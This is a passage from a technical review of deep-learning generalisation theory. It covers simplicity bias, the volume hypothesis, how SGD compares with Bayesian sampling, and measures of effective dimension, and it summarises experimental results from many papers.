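The theory doesn't determine how strong the bias is, so Valle Pérez and colleagues measured it. Their network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons each and one yes/no output. It had about 2,000 parameters but only 128 possible input combinations. There are 2^128 (about 3 × 10³⁸) yes/no functions on those combinations, and they checked that the network could express almost all of them.

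They drew up to ten billion random parameter settings and counted how often each function appeared. Some functions appeared again and again, whereas a sample of that size would almost certainly contain no repeats if all functions were equally likely. The frequencies followed Zipf's law, in which the r-th most common function has a probability of about 1/(89r). The most common function would then fill about 1% of the parameter space. Extended to all 2^128 functions, the law gives probabilities that span 39 orders of magnitude, although ten billion samples can reveal only about the first ten of those orders.

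All the common functions were simple, meaning that a standard compression method (Lempel–Ziv) could shorten each function's list of 128 outputs. When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained the network on some of the inputs, it made more errors on the rest for more complex target functions.

Even a steep bias towards simple functions can be too weak to make a random network likely to be simple, because there are about 2^K functions of complexity K. If each has probability 2^(−K), the two factors cancel and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. If each has probability 2^(−0.8K) instead, the functions of complexity 100 are together 65,536 times as likely as those of complexity 20.

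Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, tested the importance of this balance by weakening the bias towards simple functions. They did this by increasing the spread of the random weights in networks of ten tanh layers, on the same seven-input problem. With a spread of 1, random networks were about equally likely to have any level of complexity. With a spread of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but nearly all random networks computed complex functions.

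They then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. The network with the weaker bias made many more errors when the target was simple, but both did badly on very complex targets. A learner that picked uniformly among the functions that fit the training data did no better than guessing on any target. Fully connected tanh networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 also generalised worse as the initial weights grew.

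The two networks have the same architecture, so neither the number of parameters nor the set of functions they can express explains why one generalised better. But training began from the same random weights that defined the bias, and larger initial weights also change the path that SGD takes, which could itself affect generalisation. Mingard and colleagues partly address this concern by predicting how complex the trained functions would be from only the bias of random networks and each function's fit to the data. Their predictions captured the main differences between the two networks without modelling SGD.

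### From volume to a guarantee

As in the PAC-Bayes bounds, a large volume can give a guarantee that doesn't depend on the number of parameters. Suppose the target function fills a fraction p of the parameter space. A learner that draws random parameters until they fit the training data will need at most 1/p draws on average. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, explain that this learner in effect chooses from about 1/p functions, so the bound for a finite collection applies. If the learner makes no errors on its n training examples, the bound on its error on new data is about ln(1/p)/n. With p = 2^(−1,000) and 50,000 examples, that is about 1.4%.

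Valle Pérez and colleagues derived a bound for larger networks that replaces p with P(U), the fraction of parameter space that fits all the training labels. They couldn't measure P(U) by drawing random weights, so they used a Gaussian process, a model in which the outputs for any set of inputs follow a joint bell curve. Random networks with infinitely wide layers behave exactly this way, and those with wide but finite layers do so approximately.

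With 10,000 training images sorted into two classes, the bound on a convolutional network's error was 13.4% on MNIST, where the measured error was 2.3%. On CIFAR-10 the bound was 48.5% and the measured error 32.0%. Guessing would give an error of 50%, so that bound is barely informative. The MNIST bound implies that about one random network in 10⁶²⁰ fits all 10,000 labels. If every labelling were equally likely, the figure would be one in 10³⁰¹⁰. The parameters that produce the true labels therefore fill a far larger volume than those that produce a typical labelling, but still a minute part of the whole space.

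The guarantee applies to networks drawn at random from those that fit the training data. It covers trained networks only if SGD selects functions in nearly the same way.

### The assumption that real targets are simple

A preference for simple functions helps only when the target is simple, and Skalse accepts that the target's simplicity is an assumption about the world. Networks with a simplicity bias succeed on many kinds of real data, which is some evidence for this assumption.

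Pakman and colleagues raise a related worry about circularity. Whether a function generalises depends on the target as well as the training set, so we can't say that good solutions fill more of a network's parameter space without specifying the target, whereas we can say that the network is biased towards simple functions. They conclude that the large volume is a consequence of this simplicity bias and shouldn't count as a separate explanation.

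*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues against trusting simple solutions to difficult problems. Evolution took millions of years to solve problems such as vision, so a trivial solution is more likely to rely on superficial features that happen to work in the training data. This objection is serious for networks that must work in new conditions, but it matters less for the generalisation gap, because such shortcuts can still work well on held-out data of the same kind.

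### How volume relates to dimension

The learning coefficient is the exponent that describes how fast volume shrinks as the tolerated loss falls. Two functions can have the same learning coefficient but very different volumes.

One example is the model f(x) = abx, where the parameters a and b each lie between −1 and 1. For a positive slope c and a small tolerance ε, the settings of a and b whose slope is within ε of c have a total area of about 4ε ln(1/c). This area is larger for the function 0.01x than for 0.99x.

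| Tolerance on the slope | Area near 0.01x | Area near 0.99x | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.018 | 0.00004 | about 460 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0018 | 0.000004 | about 460 |

Reducing the tolerance by a factor of ten reduces both areas by a factor of ten, so each function has one effective parameter. But random settings are about 460 times as likely to land near 0.01x as near 0.99x, because many pairs of numbers have a product near 0.01, while a product near 0.99 requires a and b to be both close to 1 or both close to −1.

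Dimension may not distinguish between classifiers on a finite set of images. If no image lies on the boundary between two classes, we can change every parameter slightly without changing any label. The parameters that produce a given labelling then fill a region with as many dimensions as the whole parameter space, so the regions for different labellings differ only in volume.

Redundancy can still be the reason one region is larger than another. Suppose a labelling confines each of ten directions in parameter space to a tenth of its range and leaves the others free. The region that produces this labelling fills a fraction 10⁻¹⁰ of the space. If another labelling confines twenty directions in the same way, its region fills only 10⁻²⁰. On this account, low effective dimension is one cause of large volume.

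Whether volume or dimension matters more depends on the amount of data. Suppose the volumes around two solutions are t and 10⁻⁶√t, where t is the tolerated excess loss. The second solution has half as many effective parameters, so its volume shrinks more slowly as t falls, but it becomes the larger of the two only when t is below 10⁻¹², which corresponds to roughly a trillion examples. With less data, a Bayesian learner would favour the solution with the higher dimension.

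One of Skalse's critics in the comments suggested that working out the volume view carefully leads to the learning coefficient, or to a version of it for finite tolerance. The finite-tolerance version seems the better candidate, because the constant 10⁻⁶ determines the outcome in this example at any realistic sample size.

### Does SGD select functions by volume?

Researchers had compared SGD with Bayesian sampling before the volume view took its present form. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that the probability of a Bayesian sampler landing in a valley of the loss is proportional to the total posterior weight inside it, which favours wide valleys. SGD need not behave this way. According to *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017), SGD with a constant step size settles into a stable distribution around a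 minimum, and its settings determine how closely that distribution matches the Bayesian posterior.

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared SGD with Bayesian sampling function by function. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons to tell odd digits from even ones, using 10,000 MNIST images. They stopped each run when the network first classified every training image correctly, then recorded its labels for 100 test images. Each set of 100 labels counted as one function, so there were 2^100 (about 10³⁰) possible functions. They repeated this a million times from different random weights, and drew another million functions from the Gaussian process that approximates Bayesian sampling.

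The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the results under both methods, and their frequencies usually differed by less than a factor of ten between the two. The 913 functions that both methods found made up 97.7% of the SGD results and 99.96% of the Bayesian ones. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. Mingard and colleagues saw similar agreement for clothing images, film reviews and radar measurements, and for several variants of SGD.

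Some of this agreement may arise because both methods tended to misclassify the same few digits. Errors on different test images were roughly independent, so the probability of a whole labelling was close to the product of the probabilities for single images. Two methods that tended to misclassify the same digits would therefore agree on many functions. But similar accuracy alone didn't guarantee such a close match. A theoretical model of gradient descent in infinitely wide networks had an average error of 1.69%, but the functions it found accounted for only 65.8% of the SGD results.

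The match was much weaker when Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels. The functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the Bayesian results but only 24.3% of those from training. The optimiser's departure from Bayesian sampling made generalisation worse, with the trained networks averaging 13.4% error against 5.8% for the Gaussian process. The researchers suggest that noisy labels weaken the bias, so that differences in volume no longer outweigh the other influences on training.

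The optimiser's settings also affected the error on clean labels. With Adam, a popular variant of SGD, increasing the number of images per training step from 32 to 512 raised the average error from 1.13% to 2.67%. Mingard and colleagues call such effects second-order. That is fair when explaining why the network does so much better than guessing, which gives 50% error, but someone using the network would care that its error rate more than doubled.

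### Drawing random weights until they fit

The Gaussian process is a substitute for random sampling, so a more direct test is to draw weights at random and keep the networks that fit the training data. Chiang and colleagues did this in 2022 and reported that these networks generalised about as well as trained ones. They named the idea the volume hypothesis.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the test and found that the earlier comparison had put SGD at a disadvantage. They trained a small convolutional network on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, and collected 2,000 networks that fit these images with each method. The randomly sampled networks classified 82.8% of test images correctly. SGD reached 83.6% when it started from weights between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had done, but 96.3% when it started from smaller weights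 of a standard size.

The size of the weights matters because large weights produce large outputs. Once a network with large weights classifies the training images correctly, its loss is nearly zero and SGD almost stops, even if the images lie close to the boundary between the classes. When SGD starts from smaller weights, it keeps moving the boundary away from the images. Smaller weights don't improve random sampling, because multiplying all the weights in a layer by a positive number doesn't change the labels this network assigns. In this experiment, SGD found good functions that occupy only a small part of the volume that fits the data.

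Peleg and Hein also found that wider networks generalised better after SGD but hardly better after random sampling, while greater depth harmed generalisation about equally with both methods. They attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the effect of depth to the architecture. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves for a simple setting that random sampling generalises worse as width increases, and that gradient descent does better in wide networks. But it also proves that random sampling generalises better as depth increases, so the effect of depth seems to vary with the network and the task.

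These experiments could use only a few images, at most 32 in Peleg and Hein's case, because the number of draws needed grows quickly with the size of the training set. Pakman and colleagues reached 600 images by estimating volumes without drawing fitting networks independently. They restricted every weight to 1 or −1 and had a program move through the possible settings by flipping a few weights at a time. The more often the program had visited a combination of training and test accuracy, the less likely it was to accept a move to another setting with that combination. Pakman and colleagues could then estimate how many settings produced each combination from the size of the correction needed to make all combinations equally frequent. Some runs took more than three weeks.

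The table shows the test accuracy of their basic network, which had 75,958 weights. The third column gives the most common accuracy among the settings that fit all the training images. Random guessing among the ten classes would give an accuracy of 10%.

| Dataset | Training images | Random weights that fit | Gradient descent | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
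| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

With 600 MNIST images, typical random solutions are 65 points better than guessing, a gain attributed to volume, and gradient descent adds another 13.5 points. With 30 images, gradient descent adds more than volume does.

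Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks with more training data. This would reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with those of *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026), whose experiments used larger datasets. Pakman and colleagues say that in many of those experiments, typical low-loss networks generalised at least as well as carefully trained ones. The close match that Mingard and colleagues found with 10,000 images fits the same pattern.

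The trend is less clear if we compare the ratio of error rates instead of the difference in percentage points. On MNIST, random solutions made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. The ratio also rose between those sizes in the deeper and wider networks that Pakman and colleagues tested on MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, it fell in all three networks. Part of the shrinking difference on MNIST may therefore only reflect both methods approaching 100% accuracy. The networks also used two-valued weights, so it is unclear how well the figures apply to ordinary networks.

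Volume can be measured around individual trained networks at larger scales, but this doesn't give the total volume of all good solutions. Fan and colleagues point out that many small regions can add up to a large one. The volume hypothesis could therefore be true even if each good solution had a small volume. The hypothesis also doesn't predict whether the volume around each solution should grow or shrink with more data.

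If a learner sampled purely by volume, its starting weights would not affect the result. They do affect the result of SGD, since plain training from weights that had memorised random labels ended at much worse functions than training from fresh random weights. Another commenter under Skalse's post pointed out that networks sometimes memorise modular addition although a general solution exists, and argued that only the difference between SGD and Bayesian sampling can explain this. Skalse replied that a Bayesian sampler would also find the memorising solution occasionally, and asked whether SGD finds it more often than that solution's volume predicts, which nobody in the exchange had measured.

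In their 2025 paper, Mingard and colleagues limit their explanation to why large networks generalise at all. They think SGD probably helps networks learn useful internal features, and suggest that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases of the optimiser beyond the simplicity bias of random networks.

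## Whether effective dimension tracks and causes good generalisation

Some solutions that fit the training data generalise much better than others. If effective dimension explains the difference, it should be lower at the solutions that generalise better, and changing it should change the test error. The first prediction roughly holds in experiments with random labels, where both the intrinsic dimension and the batch functional dimension were higher than with true labels. But random labels are an extreme change, and a good explanation should also cover the smaller differences in generalisation that come from ordinary changes to the data, architecture and training settings.

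### Wrong labels and harder data

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, trained a ResNet-50 on 10,000 clothing images from FashionMNIST, with a growing share of wrong labels. They used the Adam optimiser with learning rates (step sizes) of 0.01 and 0.001. As the share of wrong labels grew, the path-norm moved in opposite directions at the two learning rates. Whether the path-norm seems to detect memorisation can therefore depend on a routine choice of learning rate.

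The bound that Valle Pérez and colleagues derived from volume did better, rising steadily with the share of wrong labels and ranking MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 correctly by difficulty. A common PAC-Bayes measure, which combines the size of the trained weights with their sensitivity to noise, gave nearly the same value for all three. These results support the volume view, which Louis helped to develop. But the bound comes from a Gaussian process, so it can't reflect any effect of the optimiser.

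Zhang and Louis also examined the compression bounds of Lotfi and colleagues. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the complexity term hardly changed as the training set grew. The compressed network made many training errors, and its training error rose towards its test error as the number of images increased. Zhang and Louis conclude that the bounds are tight mainly because they start from a large training error.

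We should partly expect a flat complexity term if the dimension of the random subspace is fixed in advance. The same number of coordinates takes about the same number of bits to describe whatever the data, so harder data lead to more training errors instead of a longer description. Measuring difficulty by dimension requires enlarging the subspace until the network fits, as Li and colleagues did.

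### Rankings of thousands of networks

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) compared more than 40 measures on over 10,000 networks. Their main results come from 2,187 CIFAR-10 networks, which cover every combination of three choices for each of seven settings, including width, depth, learning rate and batch size. They trained every network to the same loss, because differences in training loss alone can predict the generalisation gap.

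They then checked how often a measure ranked two networks in the same order as their generalisation gaps. A rank correlation of 1 means the orders always match, −1 means they never match, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. The last column below averages the correlations among networks that differ in only one setting.

| Measure | All networks | One setting varied at a time |
|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | −0.25 | −0.15 |
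| Number of parameters | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Bound based on how far each layer can stretch its input | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Path-norm | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Sharpness, scaled to the weights | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| True gap plus random noise of about 2 points | 0.71 | 0.49 |

The VC dimension and the parameter count were negatively correlated with the generalisation gap, whereas a useful complexity measure should be positively correlated with it. When only depth varied, both had a correlation of −0.91 with the gap, because deeper networks generalised better. Sharpness tracked the gap best, and when one setting varied at a time, it did about as well as a slightly noisy measurement of the gap itself.

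The last column is included because a measure can score well overall by tracking only one setting. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a measure that ranked networks perfectly by depth and otherwise guessed would score 0.36 on all networks but only 0.11 in the last column.

In the tests by Maddox and colleagues, which varied only width, or width and depth, the logarithm of the path-norm had correlations of 0.93 to 0.98 with the generalisation gap. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, the path-norm's rank correlation with the gap is only 0.37. Taking the logarithm doesn't change a ranking, so it can't explain the difference. The two statistics are not on the same scale, but so large a difference suggests that the smaller experiments overstated how well the path-norm tracks generalisation. They may have done the same for the Hessian's soft count. The measures that Jiang and colleagues list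 include neither that count nor the learning coefficient, so we don't know how these would have done.

Averages can also hide failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) judged 24 measures from that study by their worst results. It compared networks that differed in one setting, with ten random starts for each, and left out comparisons in which the generalisation gaps differed by less than the noise. Every measure predicted the wrong direction every time in at least one comparison. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, but many failed to predict the effect of changing depth. The measures were hard to judge on width because it barely affected the gap, and only 328 of 4,000 width comparisons rose above the noise. Judging a measure by one failure among so many comparisons is harsh, but an explanation of generalisation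 should at least predict the effect of adding a layer.

Two measures together can track generalisation better than one. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired four measures of sharpness with four of complexity in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*. For each pair, they took all the cases in which one network scored lower than another on both measures, and counted how often it still had the larger generalisation gap. For a ResNet18 without normalisation layers (which rescale the signals inside a network), with the size of the weights as the complexity measure, this happened in 49.5% of cases when they measured sharpness by the Hessian. It happened in 3.4% when they measured sharpness by adding random noise of about half the size of each weight.

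The most reliable measure of complexity was the size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs, which depends only on the function the network computes. In collections that mixed architectures, optimisers or datasets, this measure and finite-step sharpness together gave the wrong order in 1.7% to 6.6% of cases, compared with 8.4% to 30.7% when the size of the weights replaced the size of the outputs. All sixteen pairs of measures did poorly on one architecture, a WideResNet without normalisation, where even the best pair was wrong in 27.7% of cases. These error rates exclude every case in which the two measures disagree.

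The advantage of finite steps matters for effective dimension because the Jacobian's rank and the Hessian's soft count both describe infinitesimal steps. A count at a finite tolerance, such as Bushnaq and colleagues propose for the learning coefficient, might predict the generalisation gap better. However, Cheng and colleagues measured how steeply the loss rises rather than how many directions matter, so their work does not test this directly.

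### Effective parameters as a lack of smoothing

Another way to count effective parameters starts from predictions. Many models predict by taking a weighted sum of the training labels, s₁(x)y₁ + … + sₙ(x)yₙ, where the weights sᵢ(x) depend on the input x. In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) define the effective number of parameters as

p = n × the average over inputs of (s₁(x)² + … + sₙ(x)²).

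Suppose a model has 10,000 training examples and predicts by averaging the labels of the k nearest ones. Each of those k labels has weight 1/k, so the squared weights add up to 1/k and p, the effective number of parameters, is 10,000/k. The model has 10,000 effective parameters if it copies the single nearest label and 1,000 if it averages ten. For ordinary linear regression with fewer parameters than data points, p equals the actual number of parameters when it is computed by averaging over the training inputs.

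Curth and colleagues used this count to re-examine three cases of double descent from Belkin and colleagues. In one, the horizontal axis shows the number of leaves on a single decision tree until the tree can't grow any further, then the number of full-sized trees being averaged. Varying only the leaves or only the trees gives a curve without a second descent. The peak appears where the experiment switches from adding leaves to adding trees, and switching earlier moves or removes it. Boosting, which adds small trees to correct earlier errors, gives the same result.

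The switch is less obvious in linear regression on random Fourier features. With 10,000 training examples, each new feature adds a coefficient to fit until there are 10,000 features. Beyond that, the exact fit with the smallest norm is equivalent to fitting one coefficient for each of 10,000 combinations of the features. Further features improve these combinations without adding fitted coefficients.

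In this regression, p averaged over training inputs stays at 10,000 past the threshold, because the model returns each training input's own label. Averaged over test inputs, p falls as features are added. Curth and colleagues plotted test error against this test-input average for decision trees, boosting and linear regression on random features, and in all three cases the double descent curve became U-shaped again. They deliberately left out deep networks.

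They also object that the soft count used by Maddox and colleagues can't explain double descent in linear regression, because it doesn't fall once the parameters outnumber the data. This is correct if the existing features and the threshold stay fixed, since adding a feature then can't lower any eigenvalue. The fall that Maddox and colleagues reported for a linear model must therefore depend on another detail of their set-up.

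The U-shaped curve is less surprising than it looks. If the labels contain independent noise of variance σ² and the weights don't depend on the labels, the noise adds σ²p/n, on average, to the variance of each prediction. When p is measured on test inputs, it is proportional to this component of the test error, so it describes how well a model generalises more than it explains why.

*Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar, 2024) extended the count to neural networks by treating each training step as a small linear change. With squared error, the final prediction is then a weighted sum of the training labels, plus a part that depends on the starting weights. The approximation was close for small learning rates. In both double descent and grokking, the count on training inputs diverged from the count on test inputs. The method takes a lot of computation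 because it needs the gradient for every training and test example at every step.

### The dimension of a training path

Some researchers measure the dimension of the path the weights follow. After a network has fitted its data, stochastic gradient descent with a constant learning rate keeps moving the weights, and the settings it visits form a cloud in parameter space. The cloud's fractal dimension describes how thoroughly it fills the space at finer and finer scales. To estimate it, researchers join n points from the cloud with the shortest possible tree and measure how the tree's length grows with n. In a d-dimensional cloud, the length grows roughly as n^(1 − 1/d), so four times as many points make the tree twice as long if d = 2 and about 2.5 times as long if d = 3. Topologists call the dimension defined this way the persistent homology dimension.

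In *Metric Space Magnitude and Generalisation in Neural Networks*, Andreeva, Limbeck and colleagues (2023) instead use magnitude, an effective number of distinct points. Two points at distance d have magnitude 2/(1 + e^(−d)), which is 1 if they coincide and approaches 2 as they move apart. When all distances are multiplied by a scale factor, the magnitude dimension is the rate at which the logarithm of the magnitude grows with the logarithm of that factor. Andreeva and colleagues prove that this dimension equals the persistent homology dimension under mild conditions. A training run visits finitely many points, and a finite set has dimension zero, so in practice both methods estimate growth over a middle range of scales.

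Early results suggested that effective dimension tracks generalisation. The survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023) reports that a lower persistent homology dimension was associated with a smaller generalisation gap in several networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Andreeva and colleagues found a correlation between magnitude dimension and test accuracy, and adapted an earlier bound on the generalisation gap to use magnitude dimension. The bound also contains a term for how strongly the path the weights take during training depends on the training data.

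In *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization* (2024), Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues tested two versions of the fractal dimension, one based on distances between weights and the other on differences in the loss on training examples. They trained networks with 36 combinations of learning rate and batch size. On MNIST, the rank correlations with the generalisation gap were positive, as the theory predicts, and ranged from 0.67 to 0.88. On CIFAR-10, the loss-based version had a correlation of −0.31.

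Even the MNIST correlations are doubtful, because the ratio of learning rate to batch size correlated more strongly with the gap (−0.95 and −0.98) than either dimension did. A higher learning rate may lower both the gap and the dimension without any direct link between them. When Tan and colleagues controlled for the learning rate in a five-layer network on MNIST, the correlation between the gap and the weight-based dimension was no longer statistically significant at five of six batch sizes.

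Tan and colleagues then used a method from Liu and colleagues to produce solutions that generalise badly, training networks on random labels before the true ones. These solutions had larger generalisation gaps, as intended. If low dimension goes with good generalisation, both dimensions should be higher at the bad solutions. They were higher for AlexNet on CIFAR-10, but lower for the five-layer network on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Tan and colleagues found no pattern that explains when the measures work.

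When Tan and colleagues varied the width of a convolutional network on CIFAR-100, neither version of effective dimension tracked the generalisation gap, though the weight-based version did show double descent along with test accuracy. They suggest that the bound's term for dependence on the training data may outweigh the dimension, in which case a low dimension would guarantee little.

### The dimension of features

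The dimension of a network's features counts the directions in which a layer's outputs vary across inputs while the weights stay fixed, whereas the functional dimension concerns changes to the weights.

*On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Yadav, 2026) measures feature dimension as (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the variances of the features along perpendicular directions. For example, two equal variances give a dimension of 2, while variances of 9 and 1 give about 1.2. Among 52 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, those with higher-dimensional features in the last layer before classification tended to be more accurate. The correlation was 0.67 on ImageNet and 0.75 on CIFAR-10 after controlling for the number of parameters.

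The relation was reversed in language models that Yadav fine-tuned to classify text. The correlation was −0.96 for eight models that judged whether a text was positive or negative, and −0.94 for four models on a three-class task. Yadav also reports results for 15 generative language models, but these relate feature dimension to a quantity calculated from it, not to accuracy.

The number of classes might explain the reversal. If a network maps all examples of a class to one point and spaces K equally common classes evenly, its features have dimension K − 1. That is 1 for two classes, 2 for three and 999 for ImageNet's thousand classes. The most accurate models in Yadav's two text tasks had dimensions of 1.27 and 1.89, while the least accurate had 4.43 and 5.21. Better networks may come closer to K − 1, from above with few classes and presumably from below with a thousand.

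A low feature dimension is therefore not good in itself. A network that gives every image the same features has a feature dimension of zero and does no better than guessing. Li and Xu's bound improves when features have low rank, but it limits only the gap between training and test error. Yadav's correlations are with accuracy, which depends on both that gap and the training error.

### Changing the dimension

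A measure can predict generalisation without causing it. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin. Training produces a shorter weight vector when the margin is wider, so a shorter vector goes with a better generalisation guarantee. But doubling the weights after training lengthens the vector without changing any predictions.

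Zhang and Louis prove a similar result for deep networks that normalisation makes insensitive to the scale of their weights. Raising the learning rate exponentially during training, and adjusting the weight penalty to match, leaves the network's predictions unchanged at every step but makes its final weights much larger. Measures based on weight size can grow by orders of magnitude while the test error stays the same, so they can't be what causes the network to generalise. The Hessian's soft count has the same weakness, unlike the batch functional dimension and the learning coefficient.

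Whatever the measure, a change that doesn't alter the network's function can't affect the test error, so an informative experiment has to lead training to a different function. Other properties then usually change along with the dimension. *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2021) describes the most direct attempt, in which a penalty on the fractal dimension of the training path improved performance in several set-ups. The penalty is therefore useful, but it may also have changed how far the weights moved or how flat the solution was. Cheng and colleagues similarly note that penalising large weights often improves generalisation even though weight size is an unreliable measure of complexity.

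If penalising the measure didn't improve generalisation, that result would be hard to interpret too. Jiang and colleagues point out that the penalty might make training harder, or that ordinary training might already keep the measure low without it.

Yadav added random noise to the features of trained networks. In a ResNet18, this raised the features' dimension from 9.8 to 228.8 and lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. In a DenseNet121, noise of the same strength raised the dimension by 666 and lowered accuracy by 75.7 points. Across three networks and several noise levels, the changes in dimension and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, and Yadav concludes that the relation is causal. But noise damages the features directly, so accuracy would probably fall even if dimension had no effect. The ResNet18 result also suggests that dimension can rise greatly with little loss of accuracy.

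Yadav also lowered the dimension by keeping only the directions in which the features varied most. With nine of 512 directions, the ResNet18 lost 0.05 points of accuracy on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and with eight it lost 3 points. This fits the idea that ten classes need nine dimensions. The other 503 directions were redundant, but removing them didn't make the network generalise better.

Experiments that reduce the number of adjustable parameters give a similar result. Li and colleagues set 90% of ordinary performance as the threshold for their random subspaces, so reaching it does not show that the restriction improved performance. In *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Johannsen (2026) removed the smallest weights in stages and retrained the remaining 10% from their original starting values. The smaller networks came within 1.15 percentage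 points of the full network's performance. Most weights were therefore unnecessary for good generalisation once the experimenter knew which to keep, but identifying those weights required training the larger network first.
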